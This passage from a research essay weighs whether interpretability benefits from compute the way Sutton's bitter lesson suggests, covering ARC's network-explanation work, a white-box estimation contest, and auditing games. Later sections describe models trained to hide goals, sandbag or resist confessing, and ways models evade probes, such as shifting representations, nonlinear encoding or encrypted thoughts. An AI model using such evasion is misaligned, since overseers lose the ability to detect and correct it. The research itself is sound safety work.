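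This is probably the best evidence so far on ordinary models, but selectivity is only a proxy for how well people would understand a neuron, and frontier models are much larger and go through more training. Searching for neurons that recur in different models could also miss the problems that matter most for safety. For example, a hidden trigger that someone planted in one model would have no counterpart in the others.

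Some properties become easier to detect in larger models. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained probes to tell deceptive arguments from honest ones using the activations of the models that wrote them. The probes did no better than chance on models with 1.5 billion parameters, but were right 70–80% of the time on models with more than 7 billion and over 90% of the time on versions trained to reason. The smaller models may have had no clear representation of deception. The researchers also found about 20 separate directions related to deception in a 3-billion-parameter model and nearly 100 in models with 7 billion and 14 billion. One reliable direction is enough to monitor for deception, but removing deception from a model might require addressing all of them.

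## Whether explaining a network costs more than training it

Even if larger models have clearer parts, explaining them could take more compute than training them. In its train-and-explain conjecture, ARC conjectures that explaining a network needs at most a constant factor more compute than training it. ARC can't test this directly yet, because it has no algorithm that finds such explanations for trained networks. On easier versions of the problem, its researchers have tried to explain tiny trained networks by hand and have used algorithms to predict the behaviour of larger untrained ones.

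### Two measures of an explanation

ARC's *AlgZoo* (January 2026) collects trained networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters and describes attempts to explain three of them. For ARC, explaining why a network does well means producing a mechanistic estimate of its accuracy, which is an estimate deduced from the weights. If a network chooses between ten answers, "10%" is a mechanistic estimate, though a very crude one.

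One way to judge an estimate is by its squared error for a given amount of compute. Sampling sets the standard. If a network is right a share p of the time, testing it on N random inputs gives an expected squared error of

p(1 − p)/N

An estimate for a single network could be close by luck, so ARC adds noise to the weights and averages the error over many altered versions.

The other measure, surprise accounting, counts bits. An outcome with a probability of 1 in 2ᵏ carries k bits of surprise, so a coin flip carries one. The total has two parts:

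total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

Each check of the weights that could have come out differently adds to the first part, while reasoning that would hold for any weights adds nothing. ARC considers a network fully understood when the total is as low as the number of bits of optimisation that training used to select it. An explanation that meets this standard leaves no coincidences beyond those that training had to produce. A long list of special cases does not meet it, because each case adds bits to the total.

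### A network with 10 parameters

The three networks read a list of numbers one at a time and have to give the position of the second-largest. At each step, the network combines the new number x with its internal list h:

h ← ReLU(W_hh h + W_hi x)

After the last number, it multiplies h by a third matrix, W_oh, to get a score for each position, and its answer is the position with the highest score.

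The smallest network has two neurons and reads two numbers, x₀ and x₁, so the second-largest is simply the smaller. It makes a mistake about once in 13,000 tries. ARC explains this as follows:

1. Rescaling the neurons turns the input weights into +1 and −1 without changing any answer.
2. Because of ReLU, and because the network adds no constants, the plane of possible inputs divides into wedges that meet at the origin. Within each wedge, the second position's score minus the first's is a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where a₀ and a₁ are positive.
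3. In four wedges, checking which of a₀ and a₁ is larger is enough to show that the network answers correctly.
4. The line x₀ = x₁, where the right answer switches, runs through the other two wedges. There a₀ and a₁ have to be almost equal, and they agree to about 1 part in 2¹¹, or 2,048.
5. The network errs only in the thin slivers between that line and its own boundary, a₀x₀ = a₁x₁. They cover about 1/(2π × 2,048) of the plane, or 1 in 13,000.

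This agrees closely with the measured error rate and takes a handful of operations, whereas sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to be as accurate. The bits add up like this:

| What ARC checked | Bits |
|---|---|
| The signs of the 10 parameters | 10 |
| Whether each of 4 weights is larger or smaller than 1 in size | 4 |
| Which coefficient is larger in 4 wedges | 4 |
| That the coefficients almost match in 2 wedges, at 11 bits each | 22 |
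| Total | 40 |

Almost no surprise remains once these facts are known. ARC thinks 40 bits plausibly matches the amount of optimisation that went into the network, since training probably had to make those coefficients nearly equal, but ARC didn't measure the optimisation separately.

ARC also used the analysis to write down a network that is never wrong. But that network checks wedges one by one, and the number of wedges grows exponentially with depth. In a deep network, a list of the wedges would soon contain more bits than the weights, which ARC's standard rules out.

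### 32 parameters, then 432

The next network has four neurons, reads three numbers and is right 98.5% of the time, while a hand-built version reached 99.99%. ARC already considered checking every region too crude for a network this size, so its researchers used approximate symmetries in the network to reduce the number of calculations. They produced two estimates that take different amounts of compute. Both roughly matched sampling, whereas the estimate for the smaller network, which has 22 fewer parameters, did far better than sampling. ARC thinks it "more-or-less" has a full understanding of the larger network, though it is less sure than it was for the smaller one.

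The third network has 16 neurons, reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC worked out approximately what five of the neurons do. One holds the largest number before the latest, or zero if they were all negative, and another holds how much the latest number raised that maximum. Two more hold the maximum with one recent number left out, minus the latest number. This is useful because leaving out a number lowers the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second-largest number. Using this idea, ARC built a network with 22 neurons that is right 99% of the time.

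It still couldn't deduce the 95.3%. Most of the other 11 neurons have denser connections, and ARC couldn't match most of the trained neurons to those in its hand-built network. The descriptions of the five neurons are also approximate, and the errors matter more as the neurons get more complicated.

By contrast, sampling can estimate this network's accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points using 10,000 runs. Each run takes about 6,000 operations, so the total is about 60 million, which a laptop can do in well under a second. ARC would consider it a major breakthrough to match sampling on this network by deduction.

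Two readers responded to the challenge in the comments. One found that the activations of four neurons closely tracked the largest number so far, the second-largest so far, and how long ago the largest had appeared. The other noticed that the network got everything right when all but the two largest numbers were set to zero, and that removing almost any neuron badly hurt its accuracy. This reader later worked out which neurons are active at each step. With the set of active neurons fixed, the network reduces to a set of linear maps, which are much easier to study. Someone asked whether this analysis could be turned into an estimate of the network's accuracy, which would mean deducing correlations from the weights instead of observing them. The posted account describes how the network finds its answers but not how often it is right.

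All this is good work by the usual standards of interpretability, under which researchers would normally be happy to know what a neuron tracks and to build a working network from the same idea. ARC's test is stricter because it also requires checking whether the parts someone has left out would change the answer. A few months later, *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026), which launched a contest on random networks, still described good estimates for trained networks as challenging "even for tiny models".

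### How statistics pass through an untrained network

ARC therefore began again with networks whose weights are random. The method that Wu and colleagues developed, cumulant propagation, is easiest to follow in a version that tracks only the mean μ of each neuron and the covariance Σ of each pair, meaning how much they rise and fall together. Multiplying by a layer's weights W changes these exactly as follows:

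μ → Wμ

Σ → WΣWᵀ

The ReLU step needs an approximation. The algorithm pretends that each neuron's values follow a bell curve, which lets it calculate their mean and variance after ReLU. For two different neurons i and j, it uses

Σ_ij → p_i p_j Σ_ij

where p_i is the chance that neuron i is positive. If both neurons are positive half the time and their covariance is 0.1, it becomes 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.025. The algorithm repeats these steps at every layer.

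ReLU makes the values lopsided, so the bell curve is slightly inaccurate. The next layer adds up many such values, which mostly restores the bell curve, and more so in wider networks. To capture the remaining deviation, the algorithm can track third-order cumulants, which cover every group of three neurons, or fourth-order ones, which cover every group of four. At width 256, there are about 17 million third-order cumulants and 4.3 billion fourth-order ones before any shortcuts. At a fixed depth, the squared error shrinks as 1/nᴷ, where n is the width and K is the highest order tracked. But the error stopped shrinking with width when Wu and colleagues removed two corrections, one of which treats a neuron's own variance separately from its covariances with other neurons.

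Depth is the method's main weakness. At width 256, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight, the fourth-order version did worse than sampling. Wu and colleagues conjecture that for L hidden layers the error is at most proportional to

(L/n)ᴷ

Their experiments roughly fit this. If it holds, doubling the depth would multiply the third-order version's error by about eight, while sampling's error would stay the same relative to the variance of the output.

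*A technique census of Phase 1* (2026), a survey of methods from ARC's contest, gives part of the reason. Random weights of the size used here neither damp nor amplify an error in the mean, so the small errors from each layer add up. The census also reports a test by one entrant, Hyojun Kwon, in which moving from second to third order reduced the error 46-fold with four layers but only 1.3-fold with 32. The fourth-order version ran out of memory on a machine with 122 gigabytes.

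### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

ARC and the competition site AIcrowd opened the contest in May 2026. Entrants write a program that receives the weights of a random ReLU network and estimates the average activation of each neuron in the last layer. According to AIcrowd, a program's score is its squared error multiplied by the share of the compute budget it uses, and lower scores are better. Shares below a set minimum count as that minimum. Entrants may use any method, including sampling, but ARC strongly expected the best methods to avoid sampling.

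In Phase 1, the networks were 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep, and the budget allowed about 65,000 runs. Sampling did better than ARC had expected. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) reports that the best methods "tended to be based on variations of sampling". *Variance reduction beats closure refinement* describes how one entrant started with formulas and ended with a sampler that scored 23 times better.

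The best samplers did use the networks' weights, though. Doubling the input to one of these networks doubles its output, so only the input's direction has to be sampled. Several teams used the same set of 66,048 directions, spread very evenly over a sphere, and saved compute by skipping neurons that were almost never active. An entry from Team Puffi also used cumulants to estimate the activations at layer 9 and correct the sampled result, which reduced the error by 17.6%. The updated census, *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), lists scores for this hybrid that are about seven times better than plain sampling. The same team's purely deductive entry scored about 18 times worse than the hybrid, even though its error was 77% lower than that of ARC's third-order method in the team's tests.

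Pepper (2026), one of the contest entrants, applied the bitter lesson in *Sampling-Free Estimation of Deep ReLU Activations* by training an estimator to learn how to pass statistics through the layers. The estimator trained on about half a million random networks but scored roughly three times worse than plain sampling. The design's central mechanism used 61% of the compute, and removing it barely changed the predictions.

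These results don't show that formulas must lose at this depth. The entrant trim_qewas replaced the tracked statistics with their true values to see how well a perfect version of each method would do. jamesrahenry lists the scores, and the score of the public leader after the organisers removed two anomalous entries. Exact means and covariances would have scored about three times worse than that leader. Adding the exact skewness and kurtosis of each neuron, which describe the shape of its distribution, would have scored more than twice as well as the leader, enough to win on the public networks. Nobody knows how to calculate skewness and kurtosis accurately within the budget.

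The shape of the networks also mattered. In experiments by jamesrahenry, a basic formula did about as well as sampling at width 256 and depth 32 when each had the compute of about 512 runs. At width 1,024, the formula stayed ahead until at least 48 layers. The contest allowed over a hundred times more compute, which improves sampling but not a formula of fixed order.

For Phase 2, the organisers made the networks 1,024 wide and 16 deep, partly to give cumulant methods a better chance, and this seems to have worked. In September, an entrant in about tenth place published a third-order estimator that beat plain sampling by a factor of about 200. 504aldo explains in *Everything we tried* that ARC's third-order algorithm would have needed 3.7 times the budget, while the new version used a quarter of the budget. The new version also rebuilt most of the fourth-order information from the covariances,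 using one fitted number per layer, which halved the error without extra computation. Claude wrote all the code, while the entrant chose the directions and ran the experiments.

The leaders scored about twice as well again, using unpublished methods that 504aldo didn't know. Phase 1's cleverest published sampling was only about seven times better than plain sampling, so the leaders were probably deducing most of the answer from the weights. Prizes depend on a private re-run with new networks, so the public scores don't determine the winners, but they suggest that clever sampling does better in narrow, deep networks and deduction does better in wide, shallower ones.

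### 432 parameters against a trillion

AlgZoo supports the pessimistic reading of these results. A model with a trillion parameters is more than two billion times as large as the 432-parameter network that ARC couldn't explain. Any large language model can easily do that network's task, so ARC considers full understanding of such networks "practically a prerequisite" for understanding language models. Training the network takes very little compute, while skilled people have worked for a long time to explain it without success. On this evidence, explaining a network takes more resources than training it.

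A more hopeful reading is that hand analysis was the wrong method. ARC calls it a warm-up and wants an algorithm to do the analysis. Difficulty also may not rise steadily with size, since methods that average over many neurons improve with width, and 16 neurons is very few. The contest shows that such methods can improve quickly once they have a clear score. By September, 504aldo's score was about 70 times better than that of the covariance method supplied with the contest, although part of the gain came from arithmetic that used less compute rather than from better estimates. ARC had hoped AI systems would make this kind of progress on a well-defined measure.

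I find the pessimistic reading more convincing for now, because all the measurable progress is on random networks, which are untrained and so have no learned structure to explain. The contest therefore tests how much compute it takes to predict a network's behaviour when no explanation has to be found, but the uncertain part of Christiano's plan is how much compute it would take to find one.

ARC also expects the approximations to stop working well at some point during training. Wu and colleagues saw a possible sign of this when they used their estimates to train a network of width 8 to imitate one of width 16. The training worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, perhaps because their guarantees cover only random networks. They suggest splitting the weights into a structured part, which training selected, and a random part that the existing method could handle, but they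 haven't yet worked out how.

Random networks could also make the problem look harder than it is, because structure can help. It did in the 10-parameter network, where a few facts about the weights replaced tens of thousands of runs. ARC has challenged other researchers to match sampling on the 432-parameter network. An algorithm that did so would be much better evidence than another record on random weights, especially if it found the explanation during training and used a similar amount of compute.

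## Whether understanding has a score that compute can improve

ARC's contest gave entrants a score that anyone could compute, and they improved it quickly. Sutton's cases all had such a score, and improving it was what the builders wanted. His lesson applies to understanding only if understanding also has a score, computers can calculate it without people, and raising it gives people the understanding they wanted.

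Researchers have many candidate scores for understanding, including ARC's squared error, DeepMind's proxy tasks and Steinhardt's prediction tasks for assistants, but they haven't settled on one. In November 2026, Barez and colleagues still saw a need for standardised evaluation and proposed a framework with five separate dimensions.

### Gao's two tests

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao cites two kinds of test to argue that research on full understanding already gets good feedback from experiments.

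The first checks explanations of features. As in OpenAI's 2023 work on labelling neurons, a simulator uses a written explanation to predict activations on new text. Researchers then replace the model's real activations with the predictions and measure how much worse the model gets at its task. If the explanations were complete, it wouldn't get worse.

The second is the usual check that a circuit on its own behaves like the whole model. Its strictness depends on what researchers put in place of the removed parts. The GPT-2 study of Mary and John used average activations from similar sentences, which still carried the information that the sentence was about two people and a gift. Gao's team used averages over all kinds of training text, which didn't provide this kind of information about the task. A stricter method, causal scrubbing, swaps in activations from other inputs that should make no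 difference if the explanation is right.

Computers can run both tests without people. But Gao writes that the strongest versions his field can devise give every existing method "a score of precisely zero". That isn't surprising, since GPT-4 got much worse even when researchers replaced one layer's activations with an SAE's reconstruction, and activations simulated from short explanations would be even less accurate. Zero is an accurate score for these methods, but it can't guide search or learning because it doesn't show which of two attempts is better.

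Gao proposes using weaker tests now and making them stricter as methods improve. He compares this to research on AI capabilities, which advanced rapidly although nobody could define general intelligence. But weak tests let bad explanations through. For example, pruning produced a circuit of about 30 nodes for a nonsense task. Gao also points out that results on a stricter test look no more impressive than older results on an easier one, so researchers have little reason to switch. Chess researchers never had this problem, because the rules of chess stayed the same while the programs improved.

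### Games with a planted secret

In an auditing game, one group trains a model to have a hidden goal or habit, and investigators who don't know what it is try to find it. The group knows what it planted, so the investigators' answers can be marked. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran such a game in 2025, using a model they had trained to exploit flaws in its rewards and to conceal this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams found the goal.

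People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes AI agents that can play it repeatedly. An agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools found the goal in 13% of attempts. When many agents worked in parallel and pooled their findings, the figure rose to 42%, so more compute improved the score. Interpretability tools and the search of training data were key to winning. However, the researchers had developed the agents on the same game, so the results may overstate the agents' ability.

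AuditBench tested whether this holds more widely. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, each with one of 14 habits, such as flattering users or secretly favouring Russia's interests. They implanted each habit in two ways, with example conversations or with documents describing it, and then used two methods to train the models not to confess. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model and could make ten guesses about its habit.

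With ordinary chat alone, the agent found the habit 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without looking inside the model, by having a second AI write many passages for the model to continue as plain text rather than as chat. Interpretability tools raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. On models with the stronger training, the agent did slightly worse with these tools than with chat alone.

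Part of the problem was that the agent didn't use the evidence well. One model cheated on programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. SAE features pointed to the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A better investigator might learn more from the same tools. In some cases, though, questioning isn't enough. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 game in which auditors without access to the models' internals couldn't identify those that deliberately underperformed.

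Auditing already works fairly well on models that aren't hiding anything. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an auditing agent identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic openly and did not flag two harmless ones.

### When the model's own explanation is false

An internal tool can seem useful merely because it prompts the investigator to ask better questions. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, controlled for this by deciding in advance how much a model would reveal. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule, such as whether to buy a car given its colour, year and eight other facts. Some models learned to explain their rule honestly, some learned to give a false explanation, and the rest had no training in explaining. An AI investigator saw ten decisions,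 sometimes with the output of one tool, and had to predict others. Its accuracy was as follows:

| What the investigator saw besides the ten decisions | No explanation training | Honest explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| SAE features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
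| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

When models were honest, asking them worked best. When they weren't, only gradient-based methods helped, which estimate how strongly each fact affects the decision. Relevance patching was the best of these. Most other tools mainly reflected which facts the model was reading, whether or not it used them.

Zhong and colleagues then tried something close to Sutton's recipe. They had Claude Code spend about 25 hours and $600 trying to raise the investigator's score. It tested 78 versions and gained one or two points over relevance patching, mostly within the margin of error, without finding any new source of information. That budget is tiny by the standards of AI training, so a larger search might still succeed. But compute didn't improve the score much here, even though the score was cheap, automatic and hard to dispute.

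### Predicting what would change an answer

Planted secrets may differ from the behaviour that models pick up by themselves, so Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected odd behaviour from ordinary use for *Would this change your answer?*. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 answers. When an AI investigator renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 answers. The model had evidently relied on the names instead of doing the arithmetic.

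Each such experiment yields a question with a known answer: would this edit change the behaviour? A full investigation costs one or two dollars, and no person has to grade it. The researchers gave a predictor the conversation and let it consult activation oracles, natural language autoencoders or SAEs. None of the three improved its predictions, the discouraging result Bazzani and Mossing cited. Claude Fable 5 spent a night adjusting prompts and settings for each tool, and that didn't help either. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour but almost never connected them. When an edit did change the behaviour, the autoencoder's descriptions stated the causal link only 0.6% of the time.

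Karvonen and colleagues suggest that tools do better on planted secrets because narrow training leaves a concept active even when the conversation gives no reason for it, so an investigator can look for whatever seems out of place. The cause of natural behaviour is usually something in the prompt that anyone can read. They also re-examined the four published cases in which natural language autoencoders had helped explain Claude's behaviour, including the replies in Russian, and found that Claude Opus could guess each cause from a description of the behaviour alone.

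Training on the results of such experiments raised the score. Two models became much better at predicting their own behaviour, about as good as Claude Opus 4.8 was from reading the transcript. But in a separate comparison, a model trained on the same data about a *different* model predicted that model just as well as it predicted itself. Compute improved the predictions, apparently without the model using its access to its own internals. A score that can rise this way is fine for someone who only wants predictions, but it is a poor guide to whether a model is concealing something.

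### Training a model against the signal

In all these tests the model under study stays fixed. A developer who finds an internal sign of deception will be tempted to train the model until the sign disappears. The simplest way is to add a penalty to the training loss:

total loss = task loss + λ × penalty(v·z + b)

Here z is the model's activations, v and b define a probe for the unwanted property, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Training will reduce the penalty by whatever change is easiest. The model may stop the behaviour, or its activations may shift so that the probe no longer detects it. Unlike the definition of checkmate, what a probe measures can easily change during training.

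Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, write that a concept can escape by moving to another direction, disappearing from the layer, or surviving in a form that a linear probe can't read. To illustrate the third, suppose a model stores "yes" as two numbers with the same sign and "no" as two with opposite signs. If each number is positive half the time for both answers, a linear probe learns nothing, but the sign of their product gives the answer. A commenter on Gao's post feared the extreme version, an AI that encrypts its thoughts and passes every test.

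Probes go out of date even when nobody trains against them. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), ordinary reinforcement learning on coding lowered a fixed probe's score from 0.864 to 0.714, while a probe refitted at each stage fell only to 0.792.

Refitting also matters when the probe is the training signal. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) took a Llama model with its refusals removed and trained it against probes for harmfulness. With a fixed probe, the probe came to classify the model's activations as harmless while the model's answers stayed harmful. When the researchers kept updating the probes, harmful answers became much rarer, and a new probe could still detect harmfulness afterwards. The model seldom refused, though. For example, when asked how to make a bomb, it described a "bomb" as an exceptionally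 tasty dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas.

Another safeguard is to run the probe on a frozen copy of the original model as it processes the new model's output. The new model can then lower the penalty only by writing something different, not by rearranging its own activations. Fel and colleagues found that this reduced harmfulness more than continuously updated probes did, and kept the trained model easier to monitor. In their reward-hacking tests, by contrast, letting training adjust the activations behind the probe's score badly damaged the original probe, even though the hacking stopped.

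These results, on models of up to 32 billion parameters, are good evidence against the view that training on internal signals always makes the monitor ineffective. But a model can still learn to write text that evades detection by a frozen copy, just as language models learn to exploit a fixed reward model. Refitting a probe also requires labelled examples of the bad behaviour, which would not exist for a kind of deception that nobody has yet recognised.

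### Goodfire's intentional design

The interpretability company Goodfire, where Fel and colleagues work, wants to make such training its main method. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* gives the example of a model that trains on mathematics solutions written in pirate slang and gets better at mathematics but also starts talking like a pirate. Researchers can use SAE features to break down what the model would learn from each text, and they hope to have it learn the mathematics without the slang. Deleting the pirate direction from the update fails because the model still learns the slang in another way.

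Goodfire claims that its approach is consistent with the bitter lesson, because people don't write their knowledge into the network. Software labels the features, and more computation goes into backpropagation, the general procedure by which networks learn. Goodfire also says the approach gives interpretability a measurable goal, which is to build tools that make training produce the desired result.

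Its main demonstration so far is *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026), which used probes on a frozen copy of Gemma 3 12B to reward the model for correcting its false claims. False claims fell by 58%. Only 10 of those 58 points came from the model making fewer false claims on its own. Another 35 came from inserting corrections as the model wrote, which led it to make fewer false claims later in the same text, and 13 came from the corrections themselves. Computing the rewards cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for having Gemini check every claim by web search. The probes still worked on the trained model, but Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that this might change with more training.

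Critics call the use of interpretability in training "the most forbidden technique", because it could ruin the tools people need for checking the finished model. *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* replies that this is a normal area of safety research and people should find out whether it helps before anyone uses it on frontier models. Goodfire proposes using separate tools for training and testing. Tools that need little compute, such as SAEs, would guide training, while slower ones, such as activation oracles, would examine the result. Goodfire admits that the separation is imperfect if both kinds of tool rest on the same assumptions about how networks store information.

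Goodfire's claim about the bitter lesson is fair about the method, but the method's score measures control over behaviour, and researchers can calculate it only where they can already recognise the behaviour they want. Prasad and colleagues could train their probes because Gemini had checked thousands of claims against the web, but nobody has a comparable source of correct answers about a model's hidden aims.

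### Which of Sutton's conditions hold

Compute is getting cheaper for interpreting models as well as for the models themselves, so Sutton's first condition holds. The second, a measure of success, holds for narrow questions. AI systems can now plant secrets, edit prompts and mark thousands of answers, leaving people mostly to design the test and check the graders. There is not yet such a measure for whether a person understands. In *Agentic-imodels* (2026), agents improve tools for interpreting data, and language models grade the results. The paper says it is unclear how well those grades reflect what people would find interpretable.

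The weakest step in the argument is from a higher score to better understanding, whereas Sutton could take the link between score and aim for granted. The predictions that improved most with training did not measurably benefit from looking inside the model. A harder benchmark could fix that by using only questions that can't be answered from the model's behaviour, as Pando partly does with its false explanations. But researchers can write such questions only about secrets they planted themselves, and success with those has so far been a poor predictor of success with natural behaviour.
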